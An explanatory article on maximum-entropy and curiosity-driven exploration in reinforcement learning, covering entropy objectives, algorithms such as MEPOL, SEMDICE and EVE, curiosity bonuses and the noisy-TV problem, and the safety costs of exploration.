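# Maximum-entropy and curiosity-driven exploration in reinforcement learning, and the harm it can do

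## Exploration in reinforcement learning and what counts as harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. An agent that only repeated what had worked before would learn little, so it must also explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Many methods have the agent choose some actions at random. Others reward it for reaching new or surprising situations, or for spreading its time evenly over all the situations it can reach. These rewards do not account for damage to the agent or its surroundings, and several researchers have objected that this makes the methods unsafe.

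### A robot in a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot, the agent, is in a room with a table, a vase and an open door to a staircase. Its state at each time step consists of its position and whatever else the designer has chosen to record about the room. The robot takes an action, in this case moving one step in one of four directions. The environment then passes to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of passing from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards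 count for less.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching a charging dock in another room, and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse because it arrives only after a long sequence of specific actions. If just one sequence of ten moves leads to the dock, a robot that picks among four directions at random will find it about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until then, every policy it tries gets a reward of 0, so the robot can't tell which policies are better. The usual example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player scores only on finding an object or reaching a room's exit. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) also uses this example.

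The designer could add rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to the dock. But in a building with walls, measuring "closer" correctly requires already knowing the shortest path, and Aubret and colleagues point out that finding this path is the navigation problem itself. Some tasks also have few natural intermediate stages to reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) gives the example of an aerial robot, which has either landed or crashed.

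Researchers therefore often add a second reward to the one for the task. The task reward, called the extrinsic reward, comes from the environment or the designer. The second, called an intrinsic reward or exploration bonus, is one the agent computes from its own experience, for example from how rarely it has been in a state or how badly it predicted what would happen there. The agent commonly maximizes a weighted sum, α times the intrinsic reward plus β times the extrinsic reward. When β is zero, the agent explores without a task, which is called task-agnostic exploration. Researchers hope that what it learns this way will help it with later tasks.

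### Random actions and wide coverage

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides exploration methods into undirected and directed ones, a distinction it credits to a 1992 paper by Sebastian Thrun. An undirected method picks exploratory actions at random, without using what the agent has already seen. The best-known example is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. A directed method uses the agent's past experience to steer it towards states and actions that it has seldom tried or that are likely to provide more information.

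The difference matters, for example, when a robot starts at the left end of a corridor of 101 squares and has 100 moves to explore it. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between left and right, and stays where it is if it moves into the end wall. Its behaviour is as random as two actions allow, but its leftward and rightward moves largely cancel, so it sees only about a dozen squares on average. A robot that always goes right visits all 101 squares with no randomness in its behaviour.

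Two different quantities here are called entropy. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possible values. It is zero when one value is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Policy entropy is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of action in a given state. The coin-tossing robot has a policy entropy of 1 bit per step, the maximum for two actions, and the robot that always goes right has a policy entropy of zero.

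State entropy applies the same measure to the state-visitation distribution, which is the share of its time that an agent following a given policy spends in each state. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, write this distribution as

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the discount factor gives early steps more weight. Its entropy is H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s). For episodes of fixed length one can simply average over the steps. On that plain average the robot that always goes right has a state entropy of log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, the maximum for 101 squares, while the coin-tosser stays a little under 4 bits. So the ranking by state entropy is the reverse of the ranking by policy entropy.

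The confusion still matters because soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, adds policy entropy to the reward, and people often describe it as a maximum-entropy method. It rewards varied actions, which need not lead the agent to new states. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), which proposes a method called ReMAC, restricts its claims to the randomness of the policy and reports state entropy only for reference. The state entropy estimate, from 50,500 visited states per training run, showed no consistent improvement over soft actor-critic, and the paper leaves open whether ReMAC widens state coverage.

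Random exploration sometimes works. Liu and Brunskill (2018) noted that simple rules such as ε-greedy have had surprising success in many domains, and they derived bounds on how much experience a learner needs when it explores by random walk. These bounds depend on structural properties of the environment. A random walk does badly in a long corridor with a reward at the far end, but it may be enough in a compact room.

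### Safety cost and mistakes that last

None of the quantities so far refers to harm. The common way to bring it in is a second number alongside the reward, the safety cost, which the environment charges whenever something unsafe happens. One might charge the robot 1 each time it bumps into furniture and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with such a cost c and a limit d on it. In the version that Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, use, a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode of T steps stays within the limit:

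E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

They leave this cost undiscounted because, they argue, limits in industry and robotics usually apply to real quantities that can't be discounted, such as the charge an electric vehicle takes from its battery. Quessy and colleagues instead mark each state as violating a constraint or not, and cap the probability of a violation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration.

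Yang and Spaan note that an ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the limit d is infinite. This fairly describes an agent with only an exploration bonus, since no amount of damage would put it over the limit.

The formalism has two weaknesses. First, the limit applies to the expected cost, so if falling downstairs has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that sends the robot down the stairs once in a hundred episodes counts as safe. Second, someone has to define the cost. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room contains many things the robot could damage, and listing them all may not be feasible.

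Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they learn efficiently, and most of those proofs assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other state by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe this informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, writing that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under this assumption, an algorithm can simply favour rarely visited states, because no visit can do lasting damage. Most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that is learning to fly cannot recover from a crash on its own, so in the model the crash is an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave.

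Forbidding the agent to enter a list of absorbing states is not enough to ensure safety. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there. Safety therefore depends on the whole policy, including how often it returns to a given place. They call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can still get back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. Their algorithm instead imposes a stricter condition that can be computed efficiently but rules out some exploration.

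Ergodicity also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records whether the vase is whole, the room is not ergodic, because no policy can mend a broken vase. The same room is ergodic when the state records only the robot's position, but the model then leaves out the broken vase.

### Kinds of harm

Harm to the agent should be considered separately from harm to its surroundings. A robot can harm itself by falling down the stairs or by slowly wearing out its motors, and it can also damage a vase or a wall, or injure a person in its way. García and Fernández mention both kinds of harm in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, where they write of damage to the learning system "or any other system". The distinction matters when an agent is rewarded only for exploring. A robot that breaks a wheel falling down the stairs can no longer explore,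 so it loses future reward, whereas a robot that breaks a vase can carry on exploring as before.

Either sort of harm may be recoverable or permanent. A robot stuck under the table can recover if it works itself free or if a person frees it. In the second case, the environment is ergodic only because the person intervenes, and the person loses working time so that the robot can recover.

It also matters when the harm happens. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define their field as covering safety during learning, during deployment, or both. A policy that is harmless once trained may have wrecked several robots during training. This doesn't matter if the robots were simulated, and Ray and colleagues noted that most training took place in simulators. They expected training to shift towards the real world, because things like human behaviour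 are hard to simulate, and they held that a robot should never injure anyone while exploring.

This last distinction is less clear for exploration methods. Designers usually intend an exploration bonus to affect only learning. The bonus for a state shrinks as the state becomes familiar, and the task reward then determines what the agent does. But when state entropy is itself the objective, training produces an exploration policy, as Yang and Spaan observe of the methods they build on. That policy keeps seeking wide coverage of states for as long as someone runs it.

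### The criticism

Moldovan and Abbeel wrote in 2012 that most exploration algorithms ignored safety. Amodei and colleagues observed that common rules such as ε-greedy make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They added that strategies that follow a coherent exploration plan over a long time could do even more harm, since a bad policy pursued consistently may be "more insidious than mere random actions".

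To see what they meant, suppose the staircase is at the right-hand end of the corridor. Within 100 moves, the coin-tossing robot has practically no chance of reaching it, while the robot that covers every square gets there on its last move. Directed exploration is useful because it can reach distant states, but that also means it can reach distant hazards.

Amodei and colleagues offered this as a possibility and reported no experiment. The strategy they cited for it was a bootstrapping method, which estimates a neural network's uncertainty, rather than a curiosity bonus or state entropy. They also acknowledged that real projects can often rely on a hard-coded override, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them in advance.

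An older experiment had the opposite result. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, simulated a robot that had to cross a room with one obstacle, and restarted it after every crash. The robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs when it explored randomly, but in 4,000 of 15,000 under directed exploration, in which it sought out regions where its model of the room was poor. Hazards close to the start are dangerous to a random explorer too, and it runs into them repeatedly because it does not use what it has learned. But the directed robot also learned to predict collisions, and a switching mechanism turned exploration off when it expected one. The result therefore favours directed exploration with a warning signal over random exploration without one, but the experiment did not test how dangerous novelty-seeking is on its own.

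Yang and Spaan criticize task-agnostic exploration in particular. They wrote in 2023 that researchers had given it a good deal of attention, but that its safety aspects were "still under-explored". Their example is an agent that runs a power network and causes a blackout by exploring without limits. They also state, without argument, that encouraging exploration is bound to increase safety risks. The corridor suggests that this holds where hazards lie away from the states an agent usually visits, but Thrun and Moller's crash counts are a reason not to take it as a general law.

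Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) make the most recent and most cautious claim, in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. They review the work on maximizing entropy and find that it deals almost exclusively with the unconstrained case. They conclude that such methods cannot guarantee feasibility, which means keeping within limits on safety or resources. Like Yang and Spaan, they then propose an algorithm with a constraint. Their objection is nearly true by definition, since a method that ignores a limit can hardly guarantee that an agent will stay within it. It does not imply that an unconstrained agent will exceed the limit, or by how much. For example, an agent in a room with nothing to break would not exceed a limit on breakage.

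## How maximum-entropy exploration works

The methods that Wolf, Fatkhullin and He criticized all seek the policy with the highest state entropy, H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s). Ideally the agent would spend the same share of its time in every state, but few environments allow that. A robot that has to cross a hallway to get from one room to another will spend extra time in the hallway whatever its policy. The best policy is then the one that spreads its visits as evenly as the environment allows.

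### Why the reward has to keep changing

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm takes a reward r(s) for each state and maximizes the average reward Σₛ d(s) r(s). Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that in general no fixed reward makes this yield the maximum-entropy policy. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, but maximizing state entropy can require choosing actions at random. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) illustrate this in *SEMDICE* with three states and two actions. In one of the states the agent has to choose which of the other two to go to, and if it always makes the same choice there, it never reaches the remaining state.

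Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) make the same point geometrically in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. The distributions an agent can produce in an environment form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A fixed reward corresponds to a direction, and some corner always lies at least as far in that direction as any other point of the solid. The most even distribution usually lies between the corners.

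So the reward has to change as the agent learns, and the gradient of the entropy gives its value. The derivative of H with respect to d(s) is −log d(s) − 1. The shares of time always add up to one, so the −1 shifts the score of every policy equally and can be dropped. This leaves the reward

r(s) = −log d(s),

which is high for states that the agent seldom visits and falls as it visits them more.

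Gradient ascent is sure to reach the highest point only if there are no lower peaks where it can get stuck. Entropy as a function of d meets this condition because it is concave, which means that the entropy of the average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. The set of distributions the agent can produce is also convex, so the agent can produce the average of any two of them. But learning algorithms usually adjust the policy, and entropy is not concave as a function of the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this with an agent that makes two binary choices in a row and ends in one of three places.

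To see why, suppose a robot chooses left or right at a first fork and again at a second, and that left-then-right and right-then-left both lead to the middle room. Policy A goes left at the first fork with probability 2/3. If it went left, it chooses the second turn by a fair coin toss, and if it went right, it always goes right again. Policy B is its mirror image. Each policy ends in each of the three rooms a third of the time. If the robot averages the two policies' action probabilities at every fork, it ends in each outer room with probability 3/8 and in the middle room with probability 1/4. If it instead picks A or B by a fair coin toss at the start and follows that policy for the whole run, it still ends in each room a third of the time. Drawing a whole policy at random averages the policies' visit distributions exactly.

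### The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues

Hazan and colleagues use this property to work with distributions while leaving the search for policies to existing methods. Their algorithm keeps a mixture, a list of policies with a weight for each, and starts with a single arbitrary policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the state-visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the objective, roughly −log d(s).
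3. Use a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of all the older policies by 1 − η.

The algorithm outputs the final mixture of policies. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy according to the mixture's weights and follows it throughout. This way of building the mixture is called the conditional gradient, or Frank-Wolfe, method.

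Suppose there are four states, and the current mixture spends 0.7 of its time in the first and 0.1 in each of the others. Its state entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the maximum is log 4, or 1.39. The reward is −log 0.7 = 0.36 in the common state and −log 0.1 = 2.30 in each rare one. The planner may well return a policy that goes to the second state and stays there. This policy alone is worse than the old mixture, since its state entropy is close to zero. But adding it to the mixture with a weight of 0.1 changes the visits to about 0.63, 0.19, 0.09 and 0.09, which raises the entropy to 1.04. In the next round, the reward is only 1.66 in the second state but 2.41 in the third and fourth, so the planner returns a policy that goes to one of those. If the reward had stayed fixed, the planner would have kept returning the same policy.

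The proof relies on two subroutines that Hazan and colleagues call oracles. One estimates the share of time that a mixture spends in each state, with at most a small error ε₀. The other is the planner, which must return a policy within ε₁ of the best for any reward it receives. With these in place, the algorithm comes within any chosen error ε of the best achievable value. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because −log d(s) is infinite in a state that the agent never visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant inside the logarithm, and this brings the number of states n back into the bound, which becomes

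(400 n / ε²) · log(10 log n / ε)

rounds. For the four states above and an error of 0.1 nats, this comes to about 790,000. The formula is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to practice, where researchers have stopped after a few dozen rounds.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the two oracles are. When the environment is known and has a manageable number of states, both are routine calculations. In an unknown environment, Hazan and colleagues have the agent learn from repeated episodes, assuming it can start afresh after each one. Their planner assigns the highest possible reward to every state the agent has not yet visited often enough, and in those states the agent picks the action it has tried least. The number of episodes stays polynomial, but the bound includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of states and the sixth power of 1/ε. For neural networks, there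 is no proof that the planner finds a nearly optimal policy, so Hazan and colleagues cite its record in practice.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a pendulum, and a four-legged robot called Ant. Instead of entropy, they used a closely related objective, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to d, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Its gradient is proportional to 1/d(s), which favours rare states more strongly than −log d(s) does. If a state's share falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the logarithmic reward triples while the inverse one grows a hundredfold. In all three tasks, state entropy rose with each round, and the agent covered more of the state space than a random agent did. Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same time as the mixture grew.

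To estimate d, Hazan and colleagues divided the state space into cells and counted visits to each. For the car, they used a 10-by-9 grid. For Ant, they first compressed 29 state variables to seven, which still gave a grid of about 194 million cells, and they collected 100,000 steps of data per round. Nearly all of the cells must have been empty, so the counts were a poor guide to which cells are rare.

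### Nearest neighbours and MEPOL

In a continuous state space, an agent can instead judge how crowded a region is by the distances between the states it has visited. Take N visited states, and for each one find its k-th nearest neighbour among the rest. Let Vᵢ be the volume of the ball around state i that just reaches this neighbour. The density of visits around state i is then about k/(N Vᵢ), and averaging its negative logarithm gives the entropy estimate

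Ĥ = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(k / (N Vᵢ)) + ln k − Ψ(k).

The last two terms, where Ψ is the digamma function, are a constant that corrects for bias. If the agent's visits crowd together so that all the distances shrink tenfold, the estimate falls by 2.3 nats for each dimension of the space. Some methods use the logarithm of the distance to the k-th neighbour directly as a reward, in place of −log d(s).

Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, introduced MEPOL, an algorithm that uses this estimate. It maximizes the entropy of the agent's average state distribution over a fixed number of steps T, and it produces a single policy, usually a neural network, whereas Hazan and colleagues produce a mixture of policies. The agent runs its current policy to collect a batch of states, and MEPOL adjusts the policy to raise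 the estimated entropy without collecting new data. It does this with importance sampling, which reweights each state in the batch by how much more or less likely the adjusted policy would have been to take the actions that led there. These weights become unreliable as the adjusted policy moves away from the one that collected the data, so MEPOL stops adjusting the policy when the two state distributions differ by more than a set threshold, and the agent collects a new batch.

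Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with the mixture method and with random actions. To meet the objection that the nearest-neighbour estimate favours MEPOL, which optimizes it directly, they also measured entropy by counting visits on a two-dimensional grid. The results on the grid were:

| Environment | MEPOL | Mixture method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.98 |
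| Ant | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Humanoid | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

For Ant and the simulated human figure, the mixture method did little better than chance. This looks worse than the results Hazan and colleagues reported, partly because they counted every state collected during training, while Mutti and colleagues counted a single batch from the finished policy. Mutti and colleagues also drew a new policy from the mixture at every step. This gives up the exact averaging that justifies the mixture, but they found that drawing one policy per run worked even worse.

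While exploring, Ant learned to jump and turn over, and the human figure learned to crawl and stand up, without any reward for these skills. But the designers chose what counted as a new state. To get behaviour that people could interpret, they computed entropy over seven of Ant's 29 state variables (its position and the orientation of its torso) and 24 of the human figure's 47. The number of steps T also matters. In a simulated building with four rooms, a policy trained for 200 steps concentrated on places that were easy to reach, and it covered the building poorly when it ran for longer.

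A nearest-neighbour estimate also depends on the measure of distance. Straight-line distance worked for these robots, but Mutti and colleagues expected that learning from images would need a more carefully chosen measure. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes the common solution for high-dimensional states, which is to compress them first with either a trained encoder or a neural network with fixed random weights. State entropy is still a standard way to estimate novelty in continuous spaces. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) lists it alongside prediction error and gives RE3, which needs no additional trained model, as its example.

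MEPOL assumes that the environment is ergodic under every policy, so the agent can always return to where it was. Mutti and colleagues state that this assumption lets them "exclude the presence of unsafe behaviors or dangerous states".

### SEMDICE and EVE

MEPOL discards its data after each round, because a batch describes only the policy that collected it and similar policies. APT and Proto-RL instead estimate entropy from a replay buffer, which stores everything the agent has experienced so far. If a robot spends one day in the kitchen and the next in the hall, the buffer covers both rooms evenly, even though neither day's policy did. These methods may therefore spread the agent's history across the space without ever learning a policy that covers it.

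Lee and colleagues designed SEMDICE to learn a maximum-entropy policy from stored data, whichever policy produced it. They solve for the distribution d, maximizing its entropy under the condition that the agent's arrivals in each state match the time it spends there, which ensures that some policy can produce d. A penalty keeps d close to the stored data. They convert this into a convex minimization problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a program can approximate the solution using only stored transitions. The solution gives the ratio between how often the best policy would take each action in each state and how often that action and state occur together in the data. The policy follows from these ratios.

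On small random environments with 20 states and four actions, SEMDICE was the only method of those shown that converged to the best policy. A method modelled on APT and Proto-RL filled its buffer almost evenly, but its policy fell short of the best one. Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary policy-gradient learning with fresh data at each step, which got close to the best policy but needed a hundred times as many samples. SEMDICE's version for continuous states is less exact because it estimates each action's outcome from a single stored example, which introduces a bias unless the environment is deterministic. The problem also stops being convex when neural networks represent the unknowns, and Lee and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

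Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, removed a different step. In the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, each new policy changes the distribution, so the agent has to run the new mixture and estimate d again. Their algorithm, EVE, calculates the policy from the environment's transition probabilities and never runs it. Each pair of a state s and an action a has a value q, and in the simplest case EVE repeats the update

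q(s,a) ← ½ log E[exp q(s′,a′)] − ½ log Σ P(s,a | s̄,ā) exp(−q(s̄,ā))

until the values settle. The first term looks forward to the pairs (s′,a′) that may come next, and the second looks back at the pairs (s̄,ā) that lead here. A pair gains value if it opens the way to valuable pairs and loses value if it is easy to arrive at anyway. The values are the logarithms of the entries of an eigenvector, a vector that a certain matrix only rescales. This is the matrix's left eigenvector, and multiplying it entry by entry with the matching right eigenvector gives the share of time that the best policy spends on each state-action pair. The update includes a cost for departing from a reference policy, so EVE repeatedly replaces the reference with its latest policy until the cost disappears. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that both procedures converge.

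EVE also drops the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and states that take longer to reach hardly count. Adamczyk and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for exploration, so they maximize the entropy of long-run visits. Their objective is the entropy of state-action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the average policy entropy. EVE therefore also rewards varied actions, and its best policy may not be the one with the highest state entropy.

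In a small grid world with a cliff, where stepping over the edge only returned the agent to its starting square, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations than the method of Hazan and colleagues. EVE had the full transition matrix, so these iterations were calculations that required no experience of the environment. An agent without the matrix would have to learn it, including which states lead to which. EVE has also so far required deterministic environments. It is a faster solution for a known environment, whereas SEMDICE addresses the harder case where the agent has only its data.

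### The case for uniform coverage

Researchers usually want even coverage because the agent will later receive a task that nobody can predict. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that, when the task is to reach an unknown goal state, uniform coverage gives the lowest worst-case average number of episodes needed to find the goal. In each episode the agent follows the same exploration policy until it happens to end in the goal, and from then on it returns there directly. If it ends an episode in state s with probability ρ(s), it needs 1/ρ(s) episodes on average to find a goal at s. With n states and a uniform ρ, this is n episodes wherever the goal is. Under any other ρ, some state has a probability below 1/n, so a goal there takes more than n episodes on average to find.

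In the four-state example, an agent that visits all states equally often finds the goal in four episodes on average, wherever the goal is. If the agent visits the states with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it takes an average of 1.4 episodes to find a goal in the first state and ten to find a goal in each of the others.

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that some policy achieves uniform coverage, and that the agent learns nothing from its failed attempts. It concerns where episodes end, while MEPOL and the other algorithms spread visits over a whole run. It also takes into account only the number of episodes, not any damage the agent does during them.

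The result also depends on the agent knowing nothing about the goal. Gupta and colleagues show that if the agent knows the probability p(s) that each state is the goal, it should visit states in proportion to the square root of p(s). If the four states have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an agent following this rule finds the goal in about 3.2 episodes on average, compared with four under uniform coverage. A state that nobody would choose as a goal, such as the foot of the stairs, has a p(s) of zero, so the agent never visits it under this rule.

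Eysenbach and colleagues extend the worst-case argument from goal states to arbitrary rewards on states. They assume that an agent with a starting distribution ρ learns of a reward and adapts. Its total loss is the reward it still misses after adapting plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new distribution and ρ, which represents the effort of changing. The best ρ minimizes the largest possible total loss. Lee and colleagues infer from this theorem that the uniform distribution is the best starting point.

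That inference holds if the agent can choose any single state and stay there, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose one action leads to room 1, the other leads to room 2 or room 3 with equal probability, and the agent can never leave the room it enters. Ignoring the initial step, the agent can cover the three rooms evenly by taking the first action a third of the time. But it cannot choose between rooms 2 and 3, so the only extremes it may have to adapt to are always taking the first action and always taking the second. The best preparation is halfway between these, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for rooms 1, 2 and 3. Its worst-case adaptation cost is log 2 (0.69), compared with log 3 (1.10) for even coverage. Maximum entropy is therefore a reasonable default for an unknown task, but the theorem does not show that it is best in every environment.

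The experiments support a similar conclusion. Mutti and colleagues started a standard learning algorithm from a MEPOL policy and set it tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting Ant back on its feet. It did far better than the same algorithm starting from scratch, and better than several methods with exploration bonuses. In some cases the MEPOL policy solved the task before any training on it. For two of the harder tasks, though, the researchers used policies that had maximized entropy over spatial position alone, which suited those tasks. Lee and colleagues tested SEMDICE on twelve tasks with three simulated robots, allowing two million steps without reward and then 100,000 with it. SEMDICE adapted better than the other entropy-based methods and those based on prediction error, but worse than CIC, a method that learns a set of distinct skills. Lee and colleagues think SEMDICE could improve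 by adopting CIC's techniques for representing states.

Even coverage is also not the same as learning how the environment works. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct an example with a starting state and two final states, 0 and 1. One action, the test, leads to whichever final state matches a hidden property of the environment. The other leads to either at random and reveals nothing. If the agent takes the test with probability p, its state entropy is

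h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This is highest at p = 0, because the test always ends in the same place while the random action divides the agent's time evenly. Every maximum-entropy policy therefore avoids the test, and afterwards the agent can only guess at the hidden property. If its later task is to reach a particular one of the two states, random coverage serves it well, since the test might never lead there. If the task depends on knowing the hidden property, the same policy is useless. The result concerns a finished policy on a single run, and an agent that restarts many times during training, as Hazan and colleagues assume, may already have tried the test.

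## How curiosity bonuses work

Maximum-entropy methods score a policy by how it divides its time among all states. A curiosity bonus instead scores each step as the agent takes it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the total reward at step t as

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ,

where eₜ is the extrinsic reward and iₜ is the bonus. Designers who give the bonus a weight can lower it as training goes on.

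Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximizing the sum of extrinsic reward and a bonus is equivalent to maximizing extrinsic reward while keeping the total bonus at or above some level. This constraint sets a minimum amount of exploration, unlike a safety constraint, which sets a maximum safety cost.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

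The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

i = 1/√n(s).

If the bonus is 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a robot earns 1 for its first visit to a room, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. It soon earns more by going through an unfamiliar door than by circling the room it knows. Some researchers use 1/n(s), which falls faster. Caron and colleagues note that early algorithms added a square-root bonus to make the agent optimistic about actions it had rarely tried, and that this optimism was the basis of proofs that the agent learns efficiently.

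Counting stops working when the state is a camera image, because the robot will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016 to deal with this. The agent trains a density model, a program that gives each possible observation a probability and updates it with experience. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If these numbers came from actual counting, with N sightings of the image among n observations, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count

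N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing an image once more raises its predicted probability from 1% to 2%, its pseudo-count N is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, N is about 99, and the bonus 1/√N is ten times smaller. An image the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, an agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues objected that such methods are hard to run on many copies of a game at once.

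### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another way to recognize unfamiliar situations is to check how well the agent can predict them. The agent trains a model f that takes the current state s and action a and predicts the next state s′. The bonus is the squared error:

i = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖².

The bonus is large in a new part of the building, where the model predicts badly, and shrinks as the robot returns many times and the predictions improve.

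With images, this formula gives every pixel the same weight, so leaves moving outside a window matter as much as the robot's own arm. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares compressed descriptions of the images instead. If φ is the network that compresses an image, the bonus is the squared distance between φ(s′) and the model's prediction of it. The agent trains φ together with a second network that uses the compressed states before and after a step to predict which action the agent took. The leaves don't help predict the action, so φ learns to represent mostly what the agent can affect.

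Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best model available. Only the shortage of examples is a reason to explore. Randomness causes the best-known failure of these bonuses, the "noisy TV" problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, formalize it by splitting the next observation into a predictable part g and a noise term ε that nothing in the environment explains. The average squared error is then

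(error in predicting g)² + variance of ε.

Experience can bring the first term down to zero but does not change the second. Suppose the robot can toss a fair coin and records 0 for tails and 1 for heads. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every toss earns a bonus of 0.25. The bonuses elsewhere in the building shrink to nothing, and the coin eventually becomes the most rewarding thing there. A television showing static has the same effect, whether it is already on or the agent turns it on with a remote control.

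The problem also turned up in a real game. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a forward-prediction bonus, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. They had made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, a common precaution against memorized solutions. The model therefore could not predict whether the agent's next step near a doorway would take it through, and its error stayed high. The agent behaved similarly in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

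ICM offers only partial protection. Hou and colleagues tested seven bonuses on a version of the car-in-a-valley task in which one action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. With ICM, the agent visited 91% of the bins without the noise but only 13% with it. One likely reason is that the agent's own action triggered the noise. Noise in the observation then indicates which action the agent took, so training φ to identify actions preserves the noise instead of filtering it out.

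### Information gain and empowerment

A bonus for information gain rewards the agent for what it learns from an observation, however surprising the observation was. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, which it updates after each step. The bonus is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one:

i = Σ p_new(θ) log₂ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)],

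where each θ is one possible environment. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a door is locked or unlocked. Trying the handle settles the matter and earns 1 bit. Trying it again earns nothing. Tossing a coin that the robot knows to be fair earns nothing even the first time, because neither result changes what it believes.

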